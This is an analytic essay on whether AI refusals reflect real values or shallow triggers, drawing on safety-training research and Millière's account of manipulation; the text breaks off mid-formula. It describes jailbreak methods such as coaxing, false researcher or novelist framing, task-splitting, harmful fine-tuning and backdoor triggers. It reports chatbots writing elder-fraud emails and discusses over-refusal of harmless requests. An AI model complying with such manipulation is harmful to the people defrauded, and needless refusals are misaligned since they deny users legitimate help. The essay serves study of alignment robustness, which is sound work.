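# Deep values and shallow triggers: whether the distinction is well posed for neural networks

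## The claim that an AI system has either real values or trained reflexes

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini usually decline to help with weapons or fraud because their makers trained them to. One explanation is that training gave the system a value, so that it treats harm to people as a reason not to help. The other is that training gave it a reflex, so that certain words or phrasings set off a refusal regardless of the harm. Philosophers, safety researchers and AI companies all draw some version of this contrast, often with the words "deep" and "shallow", and use it to predict which systems will resist manipulation.

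Suppose a man asks an assistant to write letters that will trick a pensioner out of her savings, and the assistant declines. It may have declined because she would lose her money, or because the request had "trick" close to "pensioner" and "savings", and similar wording was paired with refusals in its training. The text of the refusal could be identical in either case.

The difference should appear when the man comes back and, without using the word "trick", asks for three friendly letters, as if from a bank, inviting the pensioner to move her savings into a new account. If the assistant first refused because of the harm, it should decline again or at least ask some questions, since the harm is still there. If it refused because of the words, it will write the letters. An assistant that reacts to words may also turn away a daughter who wants to warn her father about people who trick pensioners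 out of their savings, because her harmless request contains all the suspicious words. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives a shorter example, "How to kill a python process", which is a programmer's question about stopping a program but shares most of its words with a question about killing a snake.

Something close to the pensioner case happened in 2025. For the Reuters investigation *We set out to craft a phishing scam*, reporters asked six chatbots to write emails that would defraud elderly people. The chatbots mostly refused when the request made the purpose plain, but they complied after mild coaxing, or after a reporter claimed to be a researcher studying scams or a novelist writing about them. OpenAI's GPT-5 first declined, saying "That's a scam, and it could cause real harm", then wrote three fundraising emails for a made-up charity once the reporter added "Please help." The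 test was informal, and newer versions of the chatbots have since come out. Still, about 11% of the 108 elderly volunteers who received a selection of the emails clicked on them, and the FBI counted at least $4.9 billion in losses to online fraud among Americans over 60 in 2024.

So the two explanations matter to anyone who has to decide how far to trust a refusal. Millière's *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* (2025) attributes the success of such manipulation to training that reinforces "shallow behavioral dispositions". Developers plan on a similar basis. In *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how the company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) generally prefer good values and judgment to strict rules, partly because they expect judgment to cope better with situations that no rule covers.

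### How a network learns to refuse

An assistant of this kind runs on a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. Engineers train it by feeding it examples, measuring how far its output is from the output they want, and shifting every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. They repeat this many times. Nobody writes the resulting rules by hand, so there is no line of code that shows why the assistant turned the man down. Lucas Hansen of CivAI, a non-profit that examines what AI can do, told Reuters that the process is "more like training a dog" than writing software.

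A language model is a neural network that takes in text, split into words and pieces of words called tokens, and gives a probability for each token that might come next. To produce a reply, the system usually picks a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. The same request can therefore get different replies.

The first stage of building a language model is pretraining, in which the network learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. After pretraining alone, a model has no particular tendency to refuse anything. In Millière's example, a model given the heading of a home manual on making anthrax will probably continue the manual. It would likewise continue a fraudulent letter.

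Developers then fine-tune the network, which means training it further on selected examples to change its behavior. They commonly begin with sample requests and good answers, so that the model learns to follow instructions. Then people compare several replies to the same prompt, and developers train a second network to predict which reply people will prefer. Further training makes the language model more likely to produce replies that the second network scores highly.

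Refusal training is the part of fine-tuning that deals with harmful requests. In its simplest form, developers pair harmful requests with refusals and mix in harmless requests with helpful answers. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, write the quantity that this training minimizes as

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha \sum_i \ell(x_h^i, y_r^i; \theta) + (1-\alpha) \sum_j \ell(x_b^j, y_a^j; \theta)$$

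Here θ stands for the network's parameters. Each x_h is a harmful request and y_r its refusal; each x_b is a harmless request and y_a its helpful answer. The penalty ℓ is large when the network gives the desired reply a low probability, and α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the harmful examples count. The formula includes requests and replies but not the reason a request should get a particular reply. As long as the word "trick" and the prospect of a victim appear together in the examples, a network that responds to the word scores as well as one that responds to the prospect of a victim.

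To see what a network learns under these conditions, the same researchers had another model, GPT-4o, remove the harm from the harmful training requests and keep everything else. A request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about getting documents out of a filing cabinet "legally and securely". Before refusal training, a version of the open model Llama 3 without the usual safeguards refused 3.6% of these cleaned-up requests. After training on harmful requests alone (α = 1), it refused all of them. With harmless examples in the mix (α = 0.2), it still refused 71%, and 45% of the paraphrases that had drifted furthest from the original wording. Training with no harmless examples is an extreme case, and the researchers counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, which is crude. Even so, the result establishes that refusal training can produce something very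 like the reflex in the second explanation. The wording of the refusals may also contribute, since *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports that formulaic openings in the training replies can make a model more sensitive to superficial cues.

A disposition is a standing tendency to respond in a certain way under certain conditions, as glass tends to break when something strikes it. A trigger, or cue, is a feature of a situation that sets off a response without the system weighing the reason for it. A working definition of a value is a standing disposition to treat some consideration, such as harm to a person, as a reason across varied situations. An assistant that declines because of the pensioner's loss and one that declines because of the word "trick" both have dispositions, so the dispute is about what those dispositions respond to.

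A case is in distribution if it resembles, by some stated measure, the cases the network learned from, and out of distribution if it does not. The choice of measure matters because the bank letters without the word "trick" are close to the man's first request in purpose but further from it in vocabulary. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) gives a starker example. It trained models on short conversations and then tested them as email agents inside a company, where they had tools to use and the messages revealed that they were about to be replaced. Developers care about such cases because they cannot train on everything. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI start from the premise that good behavior has to carry over to tasks and subjects that training never covered.

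### When the distinction is well posed

The distinction between value and reflex could seem natural and still not apply to neural networks. It is well posed only if four conditions hold.

1. Each term has a definition that does not mention the result it is supposed to explain.
2. It is clear what the terms classify: a whole system, a policy, or a single response.
3. The two classes exclude each other and between them cover the cases, or else those who use the distinction treat it openly as one of degree.
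4. Some observation could tell the two apart.

Condition 1 is easy to break without noticing. An engineer sees the assistant write the bank letters, concludes that its earlier refusal was shallow, and then cites that shallowness to explain why the refusal failed. If "deep" just means "resists manipulation", then the claim that deep values resist manipulation is true by definition and doesn't help predict what the assistant will do with the next disguised request. To predict that, the engineer needs to know something about the disposition before anyone attacks it.

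Deep values can be defined without circularity by leaving robustness out of the definition. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) defines them as things people want to want on reflection, such as loyalty or justice, and shallow preferences as things people simply want, such as one accent over another. In a separate test, each model saw a record of a user's choices in which a value and a surface feature always went together, for instance avoiding harm and formal language. The model then had to guess the user's choice when the two no longer went together. On average, the models followed the value in only 30% of cases, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. The test meets condition 1, but it measures whether a model can infer a person's values from a few examples, not whether the model has values of its own. Nobody has settled what it would mean for an assistant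 to want to want something.

Once the definition is independent, the claim about resistance could turn out false. Askell and colleagues concede that clear rules "make it harder to manipulate the model into behaving badly", even though they prefer judgment overall. For example, an assistant with a flat rule against writing to strangers about their money will not write to the pensioner, whatever the man tells it. But if the assistant weighs harm instead, he can tell it that she is his mother, that a swindler already has access to her account, and that the letters are the only way to protect her savings. If it believes him, its concern for her will lead it to help him.

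The terms "real values" and "trained reflexes" apply better to an AI system's policy, meaning the probabilities of its possible replies in each situation, than to a single response. Reuters asked xAI's chatbot Grok to write an email that would cheat elderly people out of their life savings, and Grok refused, calling the request unethical and illegal. A few minutes later, in a new chat, Grok wrote the email when given the same request. It would be odd to attribute the first reply to a value and the second to the lack of one, since the same network gave both and the difference may be due to chance. If the terms describe the policy, Grok had a certain likelihood of refusing, and the question is what raises or lowers it.

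An AI system can include filters as well as a model, and they may refuse for different reasons. Dave Willner, who used to lead trust and safety at OpenAI, told the same reporters about a sequence in which filters screen the request, the model replies, and more filters screen the reply. If a filter blocks a request containing "trick" and "pensioner" before it reaches the model, the system's refusal is a reflex, even if the model would have declined for good reasons. A single network may also behave differently in different contexts. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often in a fictional scenario when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. A finding about how the model behaves as Claude may therefore not hold for the network in general. Under shard theory, which treats values as many context-dependent influences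 on decisions, the things to classify would be the individual influences.

Condition 3 is hard to satisfy when a refusal has two causes. The man's first request contained both the word and the victim, and a network could respond to both. The refusal would then belong to both classes, and it would make sense to report how much each cause contributed. A distinction of degree can still be useful, as the one between "hot" and "cold" is. But the claim would have to change from "only real values resist manipulation" to something like "the more a refusal depends on the harm, the more disguises it will survive", and anyone sorting systems into two groups would have to say where the line falls and why.

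Some refusals may also fit neither class. Askell and colleagues worry that a model trained always to recommend professional help, even where this does the person no good, might learn to care more about covering itself than about the person. An assistant that declined the letters to keep its maker out of trouble would be responding to a consideration, and might do so under many wordings, but that consideration would not be the pensioner's welfare. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) tested models on requests for help getting around rules that were unjust, absurd or illegitimate, such as a housing policy that discriminates against families. The models refused 75.4% of the requests. In 57.5% of cases they discussed what was wrong with the rule and still declined. The requests were machine-written and another language model sorted the replies, so the exact percentages deserve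 some caution. A reflex triggered by particular words does not usually come with a discussion of the reasons on the other side, and a model acting on a value that takes account of reasons ought to change its answer when they are good. The models may have weighed the reasons and given more weight to obeying rules, or the discussion may have had no influence on the answer.

Condition 4 addresses that last uncertainty. We can't tell what produced the refusal from the refusal alone or from the explanation that comes with it, since GPT-5 cited real harm and then complied after a "please". Li and colleagues show how the same evidence can fit several values. They first trained two copies of a small model on documents that gave different explanations for the same tastes in cheese. They then trained both copies on identical statements of those tastes, such as a preference for cream cheese over Brie.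 The statements fit a liking for affordable things, a liking for American things, or no value beyond cheese. Afterwards one copy leaned toward cheaper items in art, transport and fashion, and the other toward pro-American opinions. Questions about fashion and politics revealed this difference, but questions about cheese would have been a poor way to find it.

Similarly, declining the letters is consistent with concern for the pensioner, a dislike of deception, a fear of lawsuits, or sensitivity to one word. To separate these explanations, an investigator has to find requests for which they predict different responses. This can get harder as training improves. A long enough list of triggers could produce the same responses as a value on every request tried so far. The difference would then have to show up in untried requests or in the workings of the network. If it showed up in neither, condition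 4 would fail and there would be no difference left to dispute.

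## What "deep" and "shallow" can mean

Researchers use "shallow" for several different defects. In one paragraph, *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) calls current safety training shallow because it mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply, because ten harmful training examples can undo it, and because it can depend on only a few neurons or one direction in the network's internal activity. A model could have one of these defects without the others.

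The last of them concerns where in the network refusal sits, which is a different matter from what a refusal responds to. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns that locating parts of a network that control refusal does not show that safety as a whole is merely a filter added at the end. Leaving location aside, someone who calls a disposition deep may mean any of five things:

- reach: its effect extends far into a response
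- breadth: it covers a wide range of cases
- durability: it survives pressure and later training
- endorsement: whoever has it would approve of it on reflection
- responsiveness to the relevant reason: what makes the response right is also what brings it about

### How far into a response the training reaches

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) gives the most exact definition of reach. It calls safety training shallow when it mainly changes the model's predictions for the very start of a reply, and deep when the model can return to refusing after a harmful start. Suppose the reply to the man who wants the pensioner's savings already begins "Dear customer, we have noticed a problem with your account", either by chance or because the service lets users write the opening words. A shallowly trained model will probably finish the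 letter, while a deeply trained one will break off.

Training can make a harmful reply very unlikely without changing the conditional probabilities of most of its tokens. The probability of the whole reply is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest given that token. If training pushes the first factor toward zero, the product also goes to zero, even if the second factor is still 1.

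To check whether real training takes this shortcut, Qi and colleagues compared two open models, Llama 2 and Gemma, with the versions that had no safety training. They paired 330 harmful requests with harmful answers and measured, at each position in the answer, how far the two versions disagreed about the next token. Their measure was the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

$$D_k = \sum_{w} \pi_{\text{aligned}}(w \mid x, y_{<k}) \, \log \frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(w \mid x, y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(w \mid x, y_{<k})}$$

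Here x is the request, y with the subscript <k is the answer before position k, and w runs over the possible next tokens. The divergence is zero when the two versions assign the same probabilities. Suppose we group all continuations other than a refusal together. If the safety-trained version gave a refusal a 98% chance and the other version gave it 2%, the divergence would be about 3.7. If the chances were 60% and 50%, it would be about 0.02.

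In both models the divergence was high over the first few tokens and much lower afterward. The refusals were also formulaic. The safety-trained Llama 2 opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. The version without safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but when the researchers started its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. So a large part of what safety training had added was a habit of opening with a refusal.

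The researchers then tried to make the safety training affect later parts of the reply by training the safe Llama 2 further on 256 harmful requests. In half of the training cases, the reply began with up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer before switching to a refusal. People hardly ever write such replies, which is one reason ordinary training data doesn't teach recovery. Before the extra training, the model continued a harmful answer 42.1% of the time when given its first five tokens, and 57.0% of the time when given forty. Afterward the rates were 2.8% and 4.5%, with little loss of quality on ordinary instructions.

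Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, give another reason why training concentrates on the start of a reply. Once a reply has opened with a refusal, even a model without safety training finds the rest easy to predict, so the later tokens produce little error to learn from. They prove that if the model already gives each later token a probability above 1 − ε, the gradient of its predictions there (how much they shift when training slightly changes the parameters) is smaller than C√(2ε), where C is a constant. With ε = 0.02 the bound is a fifth of C. In the two Llama models they measured, however, the probability leveled off at about one half, and at ε = 0.5 the bound is too loose to exclude anything. The theorem therefore describes an idealized version of the effect, although the measured rise in probability is consistent with it. *Rethinking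 Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) had already proposed, similarly, that the model learns the later positions incompletely.

Newer training methods extend the effects of safety training further into the response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, a 2026 paper on staged training, reports that its method suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as strongly as standard preference training over the whole response, and 2.7 times as strongly between positions 20 and 100. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) reports high divergence throughout the response on safety data and low divergence on general data.

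These results are not evidence that a model holds a value. The divergence measures how much training changed the predictions, so if developers had built concern for harm into pretraining, as *Beyond Safe Data* proposes, later training might change little and the model would look shallow by this measure. A model can also have reach without good judgment. An assistant that refuses to explain how to kill a Python process, and returns to its refusal however its reply begins, has plenty of reach but has misunderstood the question. Lyu and colleagues doubt that depth is the right target even for safety, because models could produce harmful text after a long and proper refusal. A network may also detect harm without acting on it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that internal signals of harm, read at certain special tokens, grew clearer further into a response.

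### Breadth and durability

Breadth is the proportion of relevant cases in which a disposition produces the right response, so it depends on which cases are counted as relevant. For the pensioner, these might include requests that mention a trick, the friendly bank letters, and a well-meaning grandson's investment plan that would ruin her without deceiving anyone. *OOD-MMSafe* (2026) suggests that standard training covers some kinds of cases better than others. In its tests on three models that handle both images and text, preference training worked much better on openly malicious requests than on requests whose harm lay in their consequences.

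An assistant that refuses everything would have perfect breadth on a list of harmful requests, because breadth measures only missed cases. It doesn't measure false alarms, such as refusing to help a daughter who wants to warn her father about scams.

Durability is how much of a specified pressure a disposition withstands. That pressure may be conversation, such as coaxing or argument, which leaves the network's parameters unchanged, or later training, which changes them. Qi and colleagues raised Llama 2's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9% with six update steps on 100 harmful examples. Training on harmless data, such as mathematics problems, can also break a model's safety behavior. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) attributes this to the curvature of the training objective, which gradually bends the path of training back toward the directions in parameter space that matter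 for safety, even if the first updates point away from them.

A disposition with little reach can still be durable if someone protects it. In another experiment, Qi and colleagues kept the model's predictions for the first five tokens close to their original values during later training and left the remaining tokens almost unconstrained. After the full run on the harmful examples, the model gave harmful answers 4.6% of the time, compared with 88.9% without the constraint. A constraint that was equally weak at every position barely helped (86.2%). Whoever runs the later training has to impose the constraint, so it would protect a company's own fine-tuning service but not a model that someone downloads and trains at home.

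A researcher can measure durability under later training and use it to predict how a model will respond to a swindler's story. This avoids the circularity described under condition 1 because the prediction could be false.

### Endorsement and reasons

In philosophy, calling a value deep often means that the person who has it endorses it. The usual starting point is Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). A first-order desire is a desire to do something, and a second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, some desire. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats drug addicts and wants to feel their craving in order to understand them, but doesn't want the craving to make him take the drug. The doctor's wish to feel the craving is a second-order desire. Frankfurt uses the term second-order volition for wanting a particular desire to be the one that moves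 you to act.

Frankfurt illustrates the difference with two addicts. One hates his addiction and struggles against it, but always loses. He has a second-order volition because he wants his desire to abstain to win. The other, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, doesn't care which of his desires moves him. He may still reason well, for instance about how to get the drug.

For Frankfurt, endorsement in this sense need not involve judging one's desires morally, and a person may form second-order volitions capriciously. He also says that some people who want to be kind are moved by kindness without forethought or effort. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon points out that Frankfurt's later work turned to whether a person identifies wholeheartedly with some of these higher-order attitudes rather than others.

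Ashkinaze and colleagues borrowed their definition of deep values from Frankfurt, but his definition describes people and is harder to apply to a model. If an assistant says, when asked, that it is glad to refuse scams, that statement is only another reply, and it may come from the same training as the refusals. Teaching notes on Frankfurt from Pomona College raise a similar question about people, which is whether it matters how a person's desires came to agree if upbringing caused the agreement. Most of us would say that kindness is still a person's own if they were raised to be kind. With people, though, we have evidence beyond what they say. The unwilling addict, for example, tries everything he can think of to stop. Comparable evidence from a model would be that it gave something up to keep or get rid of a disposition when nobody had asked for its opinion.

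Responsiveness to the relevant reason concerns what causes the response. If the assistant declines to write the letters because the pensioner would lose her money, it should help once that danger is gone, for example when the letters are props for a fraud-awareness class and will never reach her. Protecting its maker from a lawsuit would be the wrong reason to decline. Some researchers distinguish moral competence, which is getting the right answer for the right reasons, from moral performance.

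For Millière, depth also requires a capacity to deliberate about norms. He calls the dispositions of language models shallow because he thinks they lack this capacity, whereas people can override a first reaction by thinking about which norm applies and how strongly. But a father who snatches a child away from a hot stove acts for the right reason with no time to deliberate. The models that criticized an unjust rule and then enforced it anyway may have deliberated without acting for the right reason.

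### Cases in which the senses come apart

A woman who is afraid of spiders may know that the ones in her house can't hurt her, leave the room anyway, and wish she could be rid of the fear. Argument doesn't help, but gradual exposure often does, so the fear resists one kind of pressure much more than another.

A man who gives up meat after a lecture on factory farming is in nearly the opposite position. He wants to be someone who cares about animals, he acts because of their suffering, and he extends the principle to leather shoes, but a week later a friend argues him out of it.

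A keyword filter that blocks any request containing both "trick" and "pensioner" lets the bank letters through and blocks the daughter's request. Arguments can't change its behavior because it can't process them, and it can't endorse or regret what it does.

The honest shop assistant is a less clear-cut case. For thirty years she has given correct change and told customers which goods are faulty, without ever wondering why. Her honesty is broad and has outlasted many temptations. She would probably endorse it if someone asked, and Frankfurt's remark about spontaneous kindness suggests that this may be enough. If her honesty is a sensible habit, it also gives way when there is good reason, for instance when an angry man wants to know where his frightened wife is hiding.

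The table compares these cases with Qi and colleagues' findings on Llama 2. Reach describes a reply that a system produces token by token, so it doesn't apply to the people, or to the filter, which acts before there is a reply.

| Case | Reach | Breadth | Durability | Endorsement | Right reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of spiders | Does not apply | Narrow | High against argument, lower against exposure | No | No |
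| New convert's conviction | Does not apply | Broad | Low | Yes | Yes, while it lasts |
| Keyword filter | Does not apply | Narrow | High against argument | Does not apply | No |
| Habit of honesty | Does not apply | Broad | High | Not considered, probably yes | Usually |
| Llama 2 with its usual safety training | Short | Broad across plainly harmful requests | Low | No accepted test | Unknown |

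No two rows of the table match, and durability is a poor predictor of the other properties. For example, the filter and the habit of honesty both persist when someone argues against them, but they have almost nothing else in common.

### Whether the senses form a cluster

Someone who wants to keep the single word "deep" can accept all of these cases and treat the word like the name of an illness. Measles causes fever, a cough, red eyes and a rash. Each symptom can occur without the others, but one virus causes all four, so a doctor who sees three can expect the fourth, and a single name for the illness is useful. The spider phobia would then be like a rash from some other cause.

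A common cause could plausibly produce all five kinds of depth in values as well. If a network represents harm to people as such, and uses that representation in many of its computations, it would probably recognize harm under many wordings and at any point in a reply. The representation would be hard to train away, because so much else would depend on it. It might also shape what the model said when it judged its own conduct. This would explain why people use one word for all five senses.

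The reply succeeds only if the senses vary together across systems. To test whether it does, an investigator would need many models from different makers, with different training, and a separate test for each sense. If it does, models that score high on one test should tend to score high on the others, and four of the scores should help predict the fifth in a model the investigator hasn't seen. The investigator would have to control for general ability, since a more capable model may do better on every test for reasons unrelated to values. A sample of models trained by a single method wouldn't settle much, because the method could produce the correlation.

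Existing results partly support the reply. When Qi and colleagues extended the reach of Llama 2's safety training, the training also became more durable. After later training on harmful examples, the model gave harmful answers 55.2% of the time instead of 88.9%, and after training on harmless dialogue summaries, 2.1% instead of 23.4%. But when the later training planted a hidden trigger phrase, the model still gave harmful answers 80.0% of the time with the phrase present, compared with 90.9% without the extended safety training. These results all come from variants of one model, and Qi and colleagues note that safety depth may have several dimensions.

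*ShallowDefend* (2026) suggests that a model may be robust even if the effect of safety training doesn't extend far into its reply. Its model assesses the request, commits to a decision and then replies. The effect of safety training is concentrated around the decision and fades afterward, but the design avoids depending on a few opening words. The researchers could make the reply safer or less safe by overwriting the decision.

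Psychologists have faced the same question about human attitudes. Some attitudes last and affect behavior while others don't, and researchers have tried to explain the difference by certainty, importance, knowledge, extremity and other qualities, which they call "attitude strength". Krosnick and colleagues (1993), in *Attitude Strength*, examined whether these qualities were one thing or several, and found that some went together but no single underlying strength accounted for them all. Eaton, Majka and Visser (2008) concluded that the name is better treated as an umbrella term for separate outcomes with different causes. *Attitude Strength and Resistance Processes* found that five such qualities formed two groups, commitment to a position and how closely the attitude was tied to a person's values and sense of self, and that each group went with different ways of resisting change.

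Networks may turn out to be more uniform than people, but the human results make a partial cluster a reasonable guess, perhaps with reach and durability rising together and breadth varying independently. Endorsement is the hardest property for the reply to account for, since no one has an accepted way to measure it in a model. A defender of the single word "deep" could leave endorsement out and claim that the other four properties go together, which a large enough comparison of models could test.

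## The argument that shallow dispositions explain manipulation

Millière uses the claim that language models can't deliberate about norms to explain why manipulation works. His argument has four steps.

1. Much successful manipulation exploits conflicts between the norms that developers train models to follow, chiefly helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.
2. People resist similar tricks better, because they can stop and think about which norm weighs more in the case at hand.
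3. Preference fine-tuning, which rewards the replies that people rate highly, only reinforces particular responses to particular kinds of prompt.
4. So when a request activates two dispositions at once, the response goes to whichever one the framing activates more strongly, and the manipulator chooses the framing.

He concludes that companies will go on patching one trick after another until they can give models a capacity for explicit deliberation about norms. He takes no position on what it would mean for a model to have moral values, and he defines alignment by a system's outputs because having values might require beliefs, desires or self-awareness. Citing him to show that models have reflexes instead of values therefore goes further than he does. But his explanation also concerns how a system produces its outputs, because it appeals to a missing capacity to deliberate.

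### Duties, intuitions and the strongest disposition

Millière defines a normative conflict as a situation in which a set of norms requires an agent to do two things but the agent can't do both. The man who wants the pensioner's savings can create one by saying that he will be evicted unless the letters go out tonight. Refusing then seems to harm him, though helping would harm her as much as before. Or he can say that the letters are for a novel, so that the norm against harm no longer seems to apply. Honesty can also conflict with harmlessness when accurate information is dangerous, and with helpfulness when a user would rather hear flattery.

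Millière describes how a reasonable agent handles such cases using W. D. Ross's 1930 distinction between prima facie duties and what a person ought to do all things considered. A prima facie duty counts in favor of an act, but a stronger duty can outweigh it. In Ross's example, someone has promised to be somewhere but could prevent a serious accident by breaking the promise. The promise still counts, but preventing the accident counts for more, so the person ought to prevent it. By the same reasoning, the man's eviction would be a reason to help him find somewhere to live, but only a very weak reason to help him rob someone.

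Ross describes how duties relate to each other, and Millière relies on dual-process psychology to explain how people work this out. On this view, moral judgment involves fast, automatic and often emotional processes (Type 1) and slow, reflective ones (Type 2). The reflective processes monitor intuitive responses, detect when they conflict with a principle, and can override them. Over time, reflection also changes the intuitions. But it often fails to start, especially when people are hurried, upset, overloaded, or worried about how they look to others.

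Millière gives the example of an employee who gets an urgent call from a supposed colleague locked out of a system just before a deadline. The employee's first impulse is to help, but a careful employee asks what would happen if the story were false, whether the colleague could get the files some other way, and what the company's policy is on such requests.

He argues that preference fine-tuning leaves models without anything like this second stage. This training is shallow in two ways. It makes harmful abilities harder to reach without removing them, which fits the finding that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply. More importantly for him, it carries over only to prompts like those in the training set. A model that has learned to refuse a request about building a bomb will probably refuse one about a missile, but it may have learned nothing about what to do when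 a request brings two norms into conflict. He compares such dispositions to the moral rules of thumb that people apply without thinking, which also fail in unusual cases.

GPT-5's reversal in the Reuters test fits this account well. "Please help" gave the model no new reason to write emails for a fake charity, so if the plea changed the answer, it did so by making helpfulness more prominent.

### Whether manipulators exploit conflicts

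One objection is that the models don't understand the situation. Some tricks wrap a dangerous request in a story so absurd that any adult would see through it, which suggests that the model lacks common sense rather than judgment about norms. Millière replies that many successful tricks use plausible stories, and that the conflict would remain even if the story were true. He adds that models can usually spot the absurdity when asked directly. A strange story helps mainly by moving the request away from the examples used in training. This is a good reply to the claim that models lack the relevant knowledge, but they could still have the knowledge and fail to use it, which would be a failure of attention that comes before any weighing of norms.

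A second difficulty is that the claim may be trivially true. Every request engages helpfulness, and every harmful request ought to engage harmlessness, so in that sense any successful misuse involves a conflict, including a request in a rare language that the model's training hardly covered. Millière avoids this by treating disguised wording, harmful examples and role-play as separate methods, which manipulators often combine with conflict. The substantive claim is that many tricks work by making one norm seem more important, or another less, while the stakes stay the same.

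Other tricks hide the stakes from the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes outside testers who spent about 74 hours trying to get past the model's protections against cyberattacks. In ten sessions that the testers reported as possible breaks, they had divided a harmful task into pieces that were each defensive or educational, without showing the model the target or the overall aim. Four of those sessions ended in a working attack, always with a second, weaker model supplying critical parts. Because the harmful purpose was missing from Fable 5.1's input, no amount of deliberation would have let the model take it into account.

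Millière accepts that deliberation wouldn't stop every attack, but says the remaining attacks are generally much easier to deal with, since a separate classifier can, for example, catch strings of meaningless tokens. This is true of meaningless tokens but doubtful for a harmful project split into reasonable requests, because a filter that checks one request at a time has no more information than the model does.

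### Whether people differ from models in kind or in degree

Swindlers also manipulate people through conflicting obligations, a practice known as social engineering. They exploit respect for authority or the wish to return a favor, and often add a deadline. Millière raises the objection to his own view that deliberation can't be enough if people can deliberate and still get fooled. He answers that people mostly get fooled when they fail to deliberate adequately, because they miss the conflict or follow their first response to it. Training helps them, and he describes officials who handle national security secrets as remarkably hard to trick. He says we should aim higher still for AI systems, since time pressure and mental overload don't affect them as they affect people.

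His evidence that people are far more resilient is partly that it is hard to imagine anyone falling for the tricks that work on chatbots. That seems right for the absurd tricks. But people and chatbots differ in the conditions they face as well as in their capacities. Suppose a bank clerk sees through 99% of fraudulent calls. If a swindler could call a hundred times, and the clerk forgot each call before the next, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A clerk who remembered the first call would be on guard for the second. But a chatbot may start a new conversation with no memory of the last one, which often gives attackers the swindler's advantage, as when Grok wrote an email for Reuters that it had refused to write a few minutes earlier.

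Part of the gap may therefore come from memory and the number of attempts. The rest could still be large, but to show a difference in kind, Millière would need to establish that people have a capacity that models lack entirely. He treats human failures as times when the capacity didn't operate, and model failures as signs that it is missing. He needs evidence beyond the failures themselves to justify this difference in treatment, particularly since much human conduct is also habitual. Models that appear to deliberate are the obvious place to look for it.

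### Deliberation as a process or as a success

Millière sets out four minimum requirements for genuine deliberation. A system must reliably detect conflicts between norms, even in new contexts. It must accurately assess how relevant and strong each norm is, resolve the conflict in a principled way by explicitly weighing the considerations, and then act on its conclusion.

The first two requirements contain the words "reliably" and "accurately", which describe success. If a system has to succeed to count as deliberating, then a model that falls for a trick has by definition failed to deliberate, and its lack of deliberation can't explain why it fell for the trick. Calling a refusal shallow because it broke is circular in the same way. The problem also arises with people. An employee may think hard about the caller's story, consider company policy, and still come to the wrong conclusion. If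 we then say that she didn't deliberate adequately, we have only said that she was wrong.

Millière could avoid the circularity by defining deliberation as a process in which a system registers the competing considerations, compares them in light of the particular case, and acts on the result, whether or not the result is correct. The claim that models don't deliberate could then turn out to be false, which makes it a better explanation. But deliberation would no longer guarantee much, since the employee who reasoned badly did deliberate, and a model might do the same.

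The last requirement, that behavior should follow from the reasoning, is the easiest to test. It asks whether the weighing has any effect.

### Models that reason before they answer

Millière concludes that reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps (often called a chain of thought) before answering, don't meet his demand. He tried conflict-based tricks on DeepSeek's R1, released in early 2025, and several succeeded even though the written reasoning mentioned safety concerns. In another case, the model refused in its final answer, but its reasoning had already revealed the dangerous information. R1 was then among the best models at mathematics and logic, so he infers that skill at general reasoning doesn't bring skill at normative deliberation.

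He is more hopeful about deliberative alignment, an OpenAI method that trains a model to refer to written safety policies in its reasoning, then rewards good use of them. The o1 model, trained this way, blocked more harmful requests and wrongly refused fewer legitimate ones. It still failed 28% of the time against the most effective tricks in one benchmark.

This method is also a kind of fine-tuning, which somewhat weakens the third step of his argument. Training that rewards outputs can teach more than a list of outputs, as R1's mathematical ability shows, and *Teaching Claude Why* found that some training with reasons carried over to quite different situations. So the limits of preference fine-tuning must come from what it rewards and which cases it includes. Millière would probably agree, since he wants developers to reward reasoning about norms directly. He is less hopeful about methods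 that alter a network's internal representations of harm. He says these can make a model harder to manipulate, but they also make it refuse many more harmless requests, and they depend on the network representing harm the same way in unfamiliar cases.

*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) supports his doubts about reasoning models. The researchers studied four open models of moderate size. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activity, to predict from the activity at the first token of the reasoning whether the model would eventually refuse. Given one case that ended in refusal and one that ended in compliance, the probe ranked them correctly between 84% and 95% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The first token itself, without the internal activity, predicted almost nothing.

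A prediction isn't a decision, so they also tested how much the later reasoning could change. They cut each chain of thought off at various points, had the model produce eight answers from each point, and calculated

$$V = \mathbb{E}\,[\,4q(1-q)\,]$$

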